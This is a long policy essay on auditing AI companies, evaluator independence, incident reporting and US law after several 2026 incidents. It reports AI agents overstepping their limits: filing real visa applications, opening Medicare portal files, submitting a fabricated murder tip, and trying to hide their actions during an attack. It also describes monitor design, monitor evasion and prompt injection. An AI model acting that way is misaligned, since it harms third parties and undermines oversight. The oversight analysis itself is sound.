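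Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting fraud at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and another $27 million for other work, so Andersen stood to lose a lot of money by upsetting its client.

Under the Act, managers of a public company must assess its controls over financial reporting each year. At larger companies, an outside auditor must also give an opinion on those controls. A typical control is a rule that employees can't approve payments they requested. The auditor checks whether the rule makes sense, then samples payments to see whether people followed it.

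Written criteria, independence rules, an overseer of auditors, and penalties make these opinions worth reading. The Accord borrows the general design but does not fully include any of these elements.

| Feature | Financial controls under Sarbanes-Oxley | AI controls under the Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Written criteria | A recognised public framework; one "material weakness" rules out a clean result | Companies' own minimum standards, due by 31 January 2027 |
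| Independence | Auditors may not sell the client bookkeeping, financial systems design and several other services; lead partners rotate every five years | The word "independent", without a definition |
| Overseer | The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects audit firms and can fine or bar them | None |
| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine for executives who wilfully certify false reports | None |

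A material weakness is a flaw serious enough to leave a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss a significant error in the accounts. Applying this definition takes judgement, but it gives the auditor a standard for failing a company. An AI version could count a control as failing if there were a reasonable possibility of a model entering an outsider's system without anyone at the company noticing in time to stop it. Without such a rule, an auditor could list many problems and the board could still conclude that the company passed.

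The financial rules also give the board committee more power over the audit than the Accord does. Independent directors hire the auditor, set its pay and supervise its work, so managers can't simply replace an auditor they dislike. Under the Accord, the committee receives the auditor's reports, but managers may still choose the auditor. The Accord also doesn't require an AI company to publish any of its auditor's findings, whereas investors can read the auditor's opinion in a public company's annual report.

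Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Nvidia already have their financial controls independently audited every year, and Anthropic will have to prepare for the same audits if it completes its planned share sale. These companies could therefore copy much of what their accountants do when they set up controls and audits for AI. For now, a reader of Meta's accounts has far better assurance about its revenue than about how its models behave.

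The comparison is limited because accountants had centuries of bookkeeping practice and a common unit, money, before Congress passed the Act. Nobody has a comparable unit for alignment, and frontier models change much faster than accounting does. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. An auditing standard could handle this by setting lasting rules for who audits and what they may see, and revising the tests every few months.

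### A working control and a safe model

Under the Accord, the auditor's question is whether controls "are operating as intended". This is narrower than asking whether a model is safe.

Suppose software monitors every training run and raises an alert when a model tries to reach a computer outside an approved list. An employee must then stop the run within ten minutes. An auditor picks 100 alerts at random and finds that someone stopped the run in time in 98 of them, so the control looks good.

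But the sample contains only the attempts that the software noticed. If it notices 90% of them, the company stops about 88% of all attempts:

0.90 × 0.98 ≈ 0.88

If the monitoring notices only half of the attempts, the company stops 49% of them, and the alert records look exactly the same as if it noticed more. The auditor can tell the difference only by staging some attempts and counting how many raise an alert. Even then, the auditor learns only about the kinds of attempts it thought to stage.

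The phrase "as intended" is also a problem, because the company decides what it intends. If it designed the software to protect only its own servers, the control would be operating as intended while a model attacked someone else's.

Judging whether the model is safe means asking what could go wrong that no control covers, how bad it would be, and how much of that risk is acceptable. An auditor can help answer the last question but has no special authority to decide it, just as financial auditors don't decide whether a company is a good investment. KPMG gave Silicon Valley Bank a clean audit report on 24 February 2023, and the bank failed two weeks later. The report covered the bank's accounts and the controls over them, but many people understandably took it as a sign that the bank was sound. An AI company's announcement that it had "passed its safety audit" would probably lead people to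 make the same mistake about its model.

The safety case described in the previous section needs both kinds of examination. A test of the model reveals more about a new danger, while an audit of controls reveals more about whether the company would notice the danger and react.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September, Amodei pledged to embed outside evaluators in Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised to do the same at OpenAI. These arrangements would be closer to permanent inspection than to a yearly audit. The two companies have taken different approaches to them.

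Ten days before the Accord, Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting firm, to carry out third-party safety evaluations. Chen (2026) describes the choice as the first step in Amodei's plan to slow AI development in *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, the evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's, so they can observe training, talk to staff and see how the company builds and releases its models.

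OpenAI named four smaller specialist organisations in November, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings.

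OpenAI presents this work as supporting its commitments under the Accord. Apollo's and METR's tasks come close to judging whether the models are safe, which is more than the Accord requires. Goodfire's task sounds more like help with development, which is useful, but OpenAI shouldn't count it as an independent check.

Any such evaluator first needs access. OpenAI's list is good and includes saved versions of models from different points in training, source code, training data and monitoring systems. But assessors get "some" of the resources its researchers have, depending on what each evaluation requires, and the company presumably decides what that is. An evaluator should be able to ask for anything relevant and to publish any refusal. It also needs the model without its safeguards, because otherwise it can't tell whether the model itself behaves well or the safeguards are blocking bad behavior.

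Evaluators need complete logs as much as they need the model. If one in 10,000 transcripts contains a serious breach, an evaluator who reads 1,000 chosen at random has only about a 10% chance of seeing one, and would have to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. These figures don't apply if the company picks the transcripts. Evaluators therefore have to search the whole collection with their own tools. When they find a breach, training records can show whether it was an accident or something the company had unknowingly rewarded.

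Evaluators also need to talk to employees, who often know where the problems are. In October, OpenAI dismissed three people for, in its words, "violating our policies on accessing and handling sensitive company information". Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders can't tell who is right. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties, and evaluators will learn little from frightened staff whatever the reason for the dismissals. Companies may reasonably protect some secrets, so a written rule on what employees may tell evaluators, with protection for those who follow it, would help both sides.

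### Who pays the auditor

Independence from the client is the hardest requirement to meet. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work. The two companies announced a partnership in December 2025 and run a business group together, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. US rules would bar a financial auditor from having a business partnership like this with a client. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, which would seem to rule out Accenture. The signatories are right, although they compete with Accenture for this kind of work.

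The specialists also have conflicts of interest. Apollo helped OpenAI develop a method for training models not to scheme, so it may now have to judge models shaped partly by its own research. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports political attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has long funded work on AI risk. Evaluators may read ambiguous evidence as a sign of danger if they already believe that AI is very dangerous, or as reassuring if they are consultants hoping for the next contract.

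An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the way auditors are paid greatly affects how truthfully they report. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by the economists Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, describes how some factories were instead randomly assigned auditors who were paid from a central fund and whose readings were spot-checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so the improvement may not be due to the payments alone.

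The six signatories could copy this arrangement without waiting for Congress by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the evaluators. Anthropic is already discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money, which would remove the payment problem but depend on donors. The company also acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding.

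### A self-regulatory body

Even well-paid and independent auditors can do poor work. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, and under the Accord nobody does. The question is a good one, although her firm sells accredited AI assurance and might benefit from stricter rules for auditors.

One proposal is a self-regulatory body that AI companies would join and fund. It would write common standards, approve auditors and discipline members that broke the rules. Its staff could come from the industry and would probably understand the technology better than most officials do. It could also change a test within weeks.

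The closest American model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for securities brokers, examines them and can fine or expel them. FINRA works because the law generally requires brokers who deal with the public to join, and because the SEC supervises it and approves its rules. An AI company that disliked a decision could leave a body that lacked this legal backing.

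An industry body can also work with less formal power. American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its inspectors visit and grade plants, and poor grades can raise a plant's insurance costs. Operators take the institute seriously because an accident at one plant could shut down the others, and because a government regulator stands behind it. AI companies might share the first motive, since the attack on Hugging Face damaged more than OpenAI's reputation, but they don't have a federal regulator behind them.

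The existing body closest to a regulator is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded in 2023. According to Faisal, it will now handle communication between the Force and the signatories, which makes it a convenient place to draft standards. It would become a regulator only if it could inspect and punish its members. So far, the companies have agreed only to meet regularly and work on standards and best practices.

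Competitors who agree to delay products also risk violating antitrust law, even if safety is the reason. Government supervision would reduce that risk and make it harder for large companies to write standards that only they can afford to meet.

### Flexibility and self-grading

Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. Libertarians, including scholars at the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, have long made a similar case for new technologies in general. They argue that officials know less about a new technology than its developers do, so they tend to write rules for an outdated version, and companies then spend money on compliance that could have gone toward making the product better or safer.

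The argument is strong for frontier models, because a law naming AISI's Zero Energy range as the official test would have been out of date as soon as AISI used it. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, adds that companies need room to innovate in safety as well as in capabilities, according to WBOI's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Zuckerberg called the commitments "a significant positive step".

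Critics object that each company writes its own controls, chooses who checks them and decides who sees the result. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, doubts that self-policing deserves so much faith after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society wants legal liability and regulation, because the companies are racing each other and the public bears the consequences.

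The argument for flexibility is a good reason to let companies choose their controls, but not to let them choose a friendly auditor or hide a bad report. Rules on auditor independence and disclosure wouldn't go out of date when a new model came out, since they don't depend on how the model works. Sarbanes-Oxley takes roughly this approach, letting companies design their own controls but setting strict rules on who checks them. Flexible rules on controls and strict rules on audits would answer most of Cato's worries about technical detail, though not its general dislike of mandates.

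The signatories wrote that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress does so, the useful part would be rules for auditors, which the Accord leaves out.

### How long voluntary promises last

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up with their abilities. At the time, this was one of the strongest promises any AI company had made. Under a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

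The change has a respectable defence. If a careful developer stops while a careless one continues, the careless one ends up with the best model, and the careful one has less money and influence to do anything about it. Scott Kupor makes the same argument about China; here it applies to a domestic competitor. The defence also fits Amodei's later call for the industry to coordinate its pace, since anyone who thinks stopping alone is useless should want everyone to slow down together.

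But Anthropic's promise to stop no longer applies in a close race, when it mattered most because every developer is tempted to cut corners. The new version also commits Anthropic to publishing safety roadmaps and risk reports, which give outsiders more information about what the company is doing but don't replace that promise.

After Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked 16 of the companies that had made voluntary AI commitments to Biden whether they would keep them. Only some said they would, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, which does not mean they broke their commitments. FedScoop also cites an earlier review by MIT Technology Review, which found progress on testing by simulated attackers, cybersecurity and watermarks. Companies had more to do on reporting publicly what their systems could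 do and on giving outsiders ways to report problems. Both measures would have let other people see the companies' failures, as would the audits promised in the Accord.

The Accord may last longer because the president who asked for it will be in office until January 2029 and his officials have met the companies to set dates. But it could lapse the first time an auditor's finding threatens a profitable release. Anthropic revised its policy in public, so anyone could compare the two versions. The Accord's signatories have agreed to announce a roadmap, but only to have their minimum standards "in place", which does not require publishing them. A company that keeps its standards private can weaken them without any outsider noticing except its auditor, which the company can replace.

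## Reporting and responding to incidents

A company can weaken its private standards without outsiders noticing, but it would find it harder to hide that its model had got into someone else's computer. If companies had to report such events promptly, the government would learn how models behave without relying on anyone's promises. The Trump administration has demanded these reports since October 2026, so far through public statements rather than a law.

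### What a reporting rule has to settle

NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from a May workshop, distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting. Information sharing is a continuous exchange among developers, researchers and governments, while incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority about a particular event. Sharing can stay informal, but a reporting rule has to define an incident and specify who must report it, to whom and by when, what stays confidential, and what happens afterwards.

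Reports can reveal problems that tests before release miss, because a model does far more work in use than in any test. Suppose a model leaves its authorised scope once in every 100,000 tasks. A test of 3,000 runs has only about a 3% chance of showing this even once. If the developer and its customers run 10 million tasks a month, there will be about 100 such events. Even if monitoring catches only a fifth of them and the company reports only half of those, the government gets

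10,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 10

reports a month. Ten real cases are enough to show what kind of mistake the model makes and which safeguard missed it. They are a poor guide to how often it happens, since a fall in reports might mean that the model had improved, that the monitoring had got worse, or that the company had stopped telling anyone.

Incident reports come only after the event, which is acceptable when the damage is a few bogus forms but too late to help if the first serious failure is a catastrophe. Near-misses, events that could easily have become incidents, are therefore worth reporting too.

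### The visa applications

The incident that prompted the US process did almost no damage. In a test, an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. The copy didn't load, so the model found the real form on a live website and submitted it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) identifies this as the episode in which Anthropic's model filed 20 incomplete US visa applications. That is probably right, but Anthropic's public report didn't name the agency. The State Department supplied the visa figures separately, according to *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (PJ Media, 2026).

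The model filed one application in May 2026 and the other 19 in August. (MeriTalk, citing The New York Times, dates all 20 to 2026. PJ Media dates the August ones to 2025, apparently by mistake.) The State Department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems.

Anthropic started reviewing its transcripts in July, before most of the applications went in. It first checked hacking tests, where internet access was supposed to be off, and only later checked tests in which it had deliberately connected Claude to the internet. In those tests, a model can fill in a stranger's form without any configuration error. This order was reasonable after the attack on Hugging Face, but it left the more ordinary tests running as before.

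Anthropic told the government on Thursday 8 October that its AI agent had submitted 20 US visa applications, and published an account of this and other unintended actions. It had already cut off live internet access for some high-risk tests, and it extended the restriction to all internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour, according to HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*.

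The Super Intelligence Force, then five days old, responded on 9 October by describing the incidents as unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems. The use was clearly unauthorised, but "fraudulent" is harder to support because fraud normally requires someone who means to deceive, and nobody at Anthropic had asked for the applications.

### Eighty-four days

Two other organisations waited nearly three months to learn what a model had done. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened files on a Medicare portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that pays Australians' health benefits. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it on 10 September. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* puts the report 84 days after the breach. This was more serious than the visa case because the agent opened files rather than only submitting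 a form.

Anthropic also disclosed that on 18 July, during a test, a Claude model came across a website asking for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, invented a sighting of someone near the scene and submitted it. A spam filter caught the message before detectives saw it. Anthropic said that Claude seemed to have been producing example content, not trying to mislead anyone. That may be true, but the tip could still have misled detectives.

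| Incident | When it happened | When the company found out | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | August | 10 September |
| False murder tip (Anthropic) | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | One in May, 19 in August | Probably during the review that began in July | 8 October |

The Philadelphia police criticised the delay. The notice came 81 days after the false tip, but Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72 days, so even the strictest reporting deadline could have shortened the delay by only nine days. The rest of the delay was a failure of monitoring. A deadline that runs from discovery also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. A rule could avoid this by requiring companies to monitor their agents, or by starting the deadline when a company with adequate monitoring would have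 noticed the incident.

The Medicare delay is different. OpenAI took at least ten days to report the breach, whichever day in August it found out. A company may need a few days to work out what its agent did, but it can send a short warning first and the details later.

### What the Force demanded

In its statement of 9 October, the Force told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, cooperate with the authorities, repair any harm and prevent a repeat. It said that this "notification and remediation process is not optional". Stan quotes a later warning from the Force's leaders that delayed notification "will not be tolerated".

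UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* presents reporting as mandatory in its headline, but the article, relaying Axios, notes that the Force named no way of checking compliance and no sanction. On 17 October, according to MeriTalk, the Force's chair, Jay Clayton, used the visa case to explain why the Force was considering mandatory reporting requirements, which implies that reporting was not yet mandatory.

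Clayton also said that a developer is responsible if its product hacks a website. He may be right under existing law, depending on the case, but a company could meet that responsibility by paying for the damage from every break-in without reporting any of them to a federal agency. Anthropic's experience with export controls in June gives companies a good practical reason to do what the Force asks, but it doesn't clarify which events count or how many hours "immediately" allows.

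Emil Michael, the undersecretary of defence and a vice chair of the Force, was supposed to provide those answers. At its meeting on 15 October, the Force put him in charge of designing a system to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The AI company may be the victim of a breach, whereas a jailbreak involves a user getting around the model's safeguards, and in the visa case a model did something that nobody had asked for. One reporting channel could handle all three, but it would need different questions for each and probably different deadlines.

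At the Force's meeting on 12 November, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. As of 4 December, there was no later news of the protocol and apparently no published text. An AI company that had an incident that day would have known little more than that the US government wanted to hear about it quickly.

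### What state law requires

California and New York set deadlines for reporting AI safety incidents. California's frontier AI law gives a developer 15 days after it discovers a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred.

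New York's deadline is a fifth as long as California's usual one. Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police, which would have met California's usual deadline but been far too late for New York's. The deadlines matter less, though, than the fact that the false tip would probably not have counted as an incident in either state.

California recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

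- access to a model's weights, or theft or alteration of them, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single event
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to bring this out, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

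New York's final text largely follows these definitions. Filing visa applications doesn't meet any of them, and opening files on a Medicare portal does only if someone is hurt.

California officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation. The attack arguably fits the fourth kind of reportable incident, since OpenAI's agents had tried to hide what they were doing. But the officials' reading is a natural one, because nobody was hurt and the law requires a higher risk of catastrophe, not just deceit. However short the reporting deadline, the law's threshold is in the wrong place because it excludes the most alarming AI incident of the year.

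OpenAI notified the European Union's authorities about the Hugging Face incident. GovAI criticizes the European rules for not requiring an independent outside investigation. OpenAI voluntarily let METR and others investigate, but GovAI thinks the limits of those inquiries left important questions open.

### The ten practices of October

The federal government's best work on incidents is a voluntary document, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST's testing unit, the NSA's AI security centre and CISA published on 16 October. It sets out ten practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. It uses "SI" in the federal sense, for AI of any kind.

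The agencies define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits set by its operator. An incident counts even if it affects no outsider, and the definition covers far more than the state laws do. Including implicit limits is useful because AISI's agents deceived real people in a test whose instructions never forbade it. The word "significant" is a weakness in the definition. The visa applications do look like a control incident, as Hoefer thinks, but a company could argue that 20 incomplete forms are not significant. The agencies advise companies to score severity but leave a common scale to future work, so for now each company sets its own.

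The table gives the main advice under each practice. The entries for the later practices also draw on the lawyers' summary in National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* and on The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

| Practice | Main advice |
|---|---|
| 1. Technical controls | Give agents only the access they need; allow listed network addresses only, through a monitored gateway; use infrastructure once and discard it |
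| 2. Readiness of staff | Score severity, run drills, open a channel for outsiders' reports, bring in external auditors; start a run only if senior leaders accept the risk |
| 3. Monitoring | Define each agent's boundary; watch the model, its harness, the host computer and the network |
| 4. Protecting the monitors | Keep agents away from monitors and logs; attack the monitors in tests |
| 5. Evidence | Keep model weights, environments, tamper-resistant logs and the actions that controls blocked |
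| 6. Shutdown | Stop the affected agents automatically, pause similar ones, cancel stolen credentials, remove back doors |
| 7. Recovery | Rebuild from verified copies; confirm that monitors and shutdown work; record the remaining risk |
| 8. Affected parties | Tell everyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if they weren't its final target; share timelines and transcripts |
| 9. Government | Meet legal duties first, then voluntarily report control incidents and near-misses to NIST and the NSA |
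| 10. The public | Share details where appropriate, as early as feasible |

Much of this is ordinary computer security, but some of it is new. The agencies say operators should assume that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". That is the right assumption after a summer in which testers' configuration errors let models out onto the internet. The agencies also suggest canaries, which are traps that raise an alarm if an agent touches something outside its boundary. They warn that a model's output may contain an attack on the program monitoring it.

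In incident investigations, people should verify the key facts. Any AI that helps should come from a different model family than the model under suspicion, because models in the same family may share blind spots. This would be a real change for Anthropic, which used Claude to search its own transcripts for Claude's misbehaviour.

Recovery includes a simple test that a mandatory standard could copy. The operator replays the recorded incident against the strengthened controls and checks that they would have caught it. Unlike most requirements in this field, this test has a clear pass or fail result.

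The agencies' most unusual advice is that procedures for recovering from incidents during training should neither reinforce the original misbehaviour nor make future misbehaviour harder to detect. Penalising a model when a monitor catches it misbehaving may do the latter. The model can learn to stop misbehaving or to misbehave where the monitor doesn't look, and the developer sees no further misbehaviour in either case. The agencies don't say how to design such procedures, and nobody has a settled method.

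The definition leaves out actions that an attacker caused, for example by prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. Researchers studying why models misbehave need this distinction, but it works badly as a trigger for reporting, because on the first day a company often can't tell whether its agent was tricked or acted unprompted. A mandatory rule would work better if it required companies to report any serious unauthorised action and left investigators to find the cause.

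A TechRadar article makes a related objection on behalf of the victims. Its author runs a security company that could sell them help. The article counts about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that four developers disclosed between July and October, and about half of these actions reached an outside party. None of those outsiders was training or testing an agent, so the guidance wasn't written for them. Practice 8 asks developers to notify them, but a hospital or a visa office can learn from the document only what it might hear from a developer, not how to spot a stray agent by itself.

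NIST may fill part of this gap. It plans to revise its main guide to incident response, with one part on cyberattacks involving AI systems and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

### Who would get relief from liability

In November the Force turned from threats to incentives, and the press gave conflicting accounts of who would benefit. According to a Bloomberg report carried by the Egyptian newspaper Al-Shorouk, an unnamed official said the Force had asked agencies to limit liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, with a possible extension, so that AI companies would report them. Channel NewsAsia, relaying a statement about the same meeting, said officials had discussed how critical infrastructure providers could report attacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences.

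One of these proposals would protect a bank that an AI agent had robbed, while the other might protect the company that built the agent. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* is the best guide because it quotes the Force's own text. The Force encouraged regulators not to take enforcement action against companies whose defences AI had overwhelmed. It wrote that the risks had changed for organisations that "only a short time ago had reasonable protections in place". This describes victims of attacks, which might include an AI developer whose own systems were attacked, but not one whose model attacked somebody else.

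Relief for victims is sensible within limits. A hospital that met last year's security standard shouldn't be fined because a new model can defeat those defences, and fear of a fine may keep it from warning other hospitals. But a hospital that had ignored basic precautions for years would also have an incentive to blame AI, so the regulator would still have to judge whether the defences had been reasonable, as it does now.

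The Force can only encourage agencies. It can't stop patients from suing the hospital or stop a state attorney general from investigating. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which already shields companies that monitor their networks and exchange information about threats, was also due to expire in December.

### Candour and accountability

A useful report explains what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that the same facts help a plaintiff or a prosecutor. National Law Review's lawyers expect courts to use the October practices as a benchmark for reasonable conduct. In the same article, they advise companies to consider having a lawyer direct investigations so that the findings stay privileged. This is sound advice for a client, but it would keep some of the most useful findings from everyone else.

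The incentive is easy to write down. Suppose that reporting an incident costs a company R, that concealment costs it C if it is found out, and that outsiders would find out with probability q. A company that considers only its own costs reports when

R < qC

If outsiders discover one hidden incident in ten, the consequences of being caught hiding an incident must be more than ten times as severe as those of reporting it for a company to have an incentive to report. A government can reduce the consequences of reporting by protecting reports, penalize concealment, or make discovery more likely with auditors and protected whistleblowers. Bloomberg described the November proposal as a turn away from earlier threats of punishment. A government could combine leniency for prompt reports with penalties for hidden incidents, even for the same company.

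Aviation has collected confidential incident reports for half a century. On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington Dulles flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a confidential reporting system. Pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could take away their licences, so the FAA handed the system to NASA in 1976.

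NASA removes names from the aviation safety reports it receives and publishes the lessons that others can use. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a fine or suspension, although the FAA may still record the violation. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents. The US armed forces also collect reports of close calls. *Maximizing Mishap Prevention Through Effective Near Miss Reporting* (2025), a study by the defence research organisation CNA, mentions an Air Force programme for aviators and a Navy database on cranes.

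The Force is a poor substitute for NASA because one of its leaders, Andrew Ferguson, also heads the Federal Trade Commission, which Bloomberg says has been preparing for legal action against AI companies over product safety. A company that reports its own failures to the Force is therefore giving them to someone who may sue it. NIST is a much better place for confidential reports because it doesn't regulate anyone, and the October practices already direct them there and to the NSA. But NIST can't promise that other agencies won't use what it receives, and only Congress could give that promise full legal force.

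Anonymity would also work less well for AI than for aviation. The US has hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies have the most capable AI models, so anyone in the industry could guess which company a report was about. Pilots also report their own mistakes, usually without consequences for their employer. In an AI company, engineers see the near-misses, but managers with a product to sell decide whether to report them. Letting engineers report directly to NIST, with protection from dismissal, would bring the system closer to the one pilots have.

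Aviation excludes accidents from confidential reporting, a rule that is also worth copying. Developers could report near-misses and harmless departures from instructions to NIST in confidence, so that other developers hear about them in time. If an agent opens a stranger's files or sends the police a false tip, the people affected should be told promptly and keep their right to sue. The law could protect the company's analysis of what went wrong but not the facts, and a company that reported late could lose even that protection.

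## What would make a standard binding

A duty to tell victims promptly, or a rule that protects engineers who report near-misses, works only if somebody can enforce it. In the United States, enforcement power could come from existing laws, a new act of Congress, or the states. Federal officials have mostly pointed to existing law. Scott Kupor has cited product liability, and Jay Clayton has said that a developer is responsible if its product hacks a website.

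### What existing law can reach

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. It treats a claim as deceptive if the claim would probably mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their choices. The FTC could easily bring a case against a company that falsely advertised its model as audited. The Accord's promise about "unintended" access would be harder to enforce, because a company whose model had broken into someone else's network could reply that it had promised controls and had built them.

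The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim. It can obtain an order against the company, then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. A company can also avoid enforcement by promising less, or by changing a promise openly, as Anthropic did with its commitment to pause training. So the FTC can enforce clear promises but can't require companies to make them. It can also act against unfair practices when no promise was made, as it has against businesses with careless data security. But it would have to show substantial harm that consumers couldn't reasonably avoid, and many of the incidents of 2026 harmed no consumers.

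Product liability, which is mostly state law, lets people claim compensation from the maker of a defective product that injures them or damages their property, often without proving that the maker was careless. Courts still disagree about whether software is a product. They also usually don't award compensation for purely financial losses in these cases, which excludes much of the harm an AI agent is likely to do to a business.

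Computer crime law has a different gap. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization". Suppose a company sets an agent a hacking exercise, and the agent gets stuck and breaks into a hospital's server that nobody had mentioned. Prosecutors can't charge the agent because it isn't a person, and the employees intended to attack only the practice target.

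A prosecutor might argue that the company knew what would happen. In AISI's simulations, Astra attacked outside targets in 0.4% of runs even when its instructions were fairly explicit. If a company ran 1,000 similar tasks on the real internet, and the runs were independent, the chance of at least one attack would be

1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

A jury could well call that reckless. But the statute requires intentional access even where it punishes reckless damage, and being nearly certain that some agent will attack some computer is not obviously the same as intending to access this one. The hospital would face the same difficulty if it sued under the Act.

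The hospital's best chance would be an ordinary negligence claim. After the summer of 2026, no developer could plausibly call such a break-in unforeseeable, and the hospital could cite the federal practices of October as a measure of reasonable care. If the agent had only opened some files and left, as in the Australian Medicare case, there might be little damage to claim for.

Clayton is therefore probably right that a court could make a developer pay for a break-in that caused clear damage. But these laws don't generally require anyone to test a model before release, hire an auditor or tell the government about a near miss.

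### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft of 4 June. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the drafters split it up because up to eight committees would have had a say in it. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists three more sponsors, two of them Republicans.

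The duties increase with the developer's size. The table is based on the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office and the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
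| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending in 36 months | Register; publish and follow a safety framework; undergo a yearly outside audit; report risks from internal use |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending in 36 months | Retain a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

Counting spending is an improvement on the state laws, which count only revenue. But a developer needs both spending and revenue to reach the higher tiers, so a laboratory that had spent $20 billion and sold nothing would not reach them.

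A more serious flaw is that the official in charge, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Only Congress could lower them as the computing power needed for a given capability falls.

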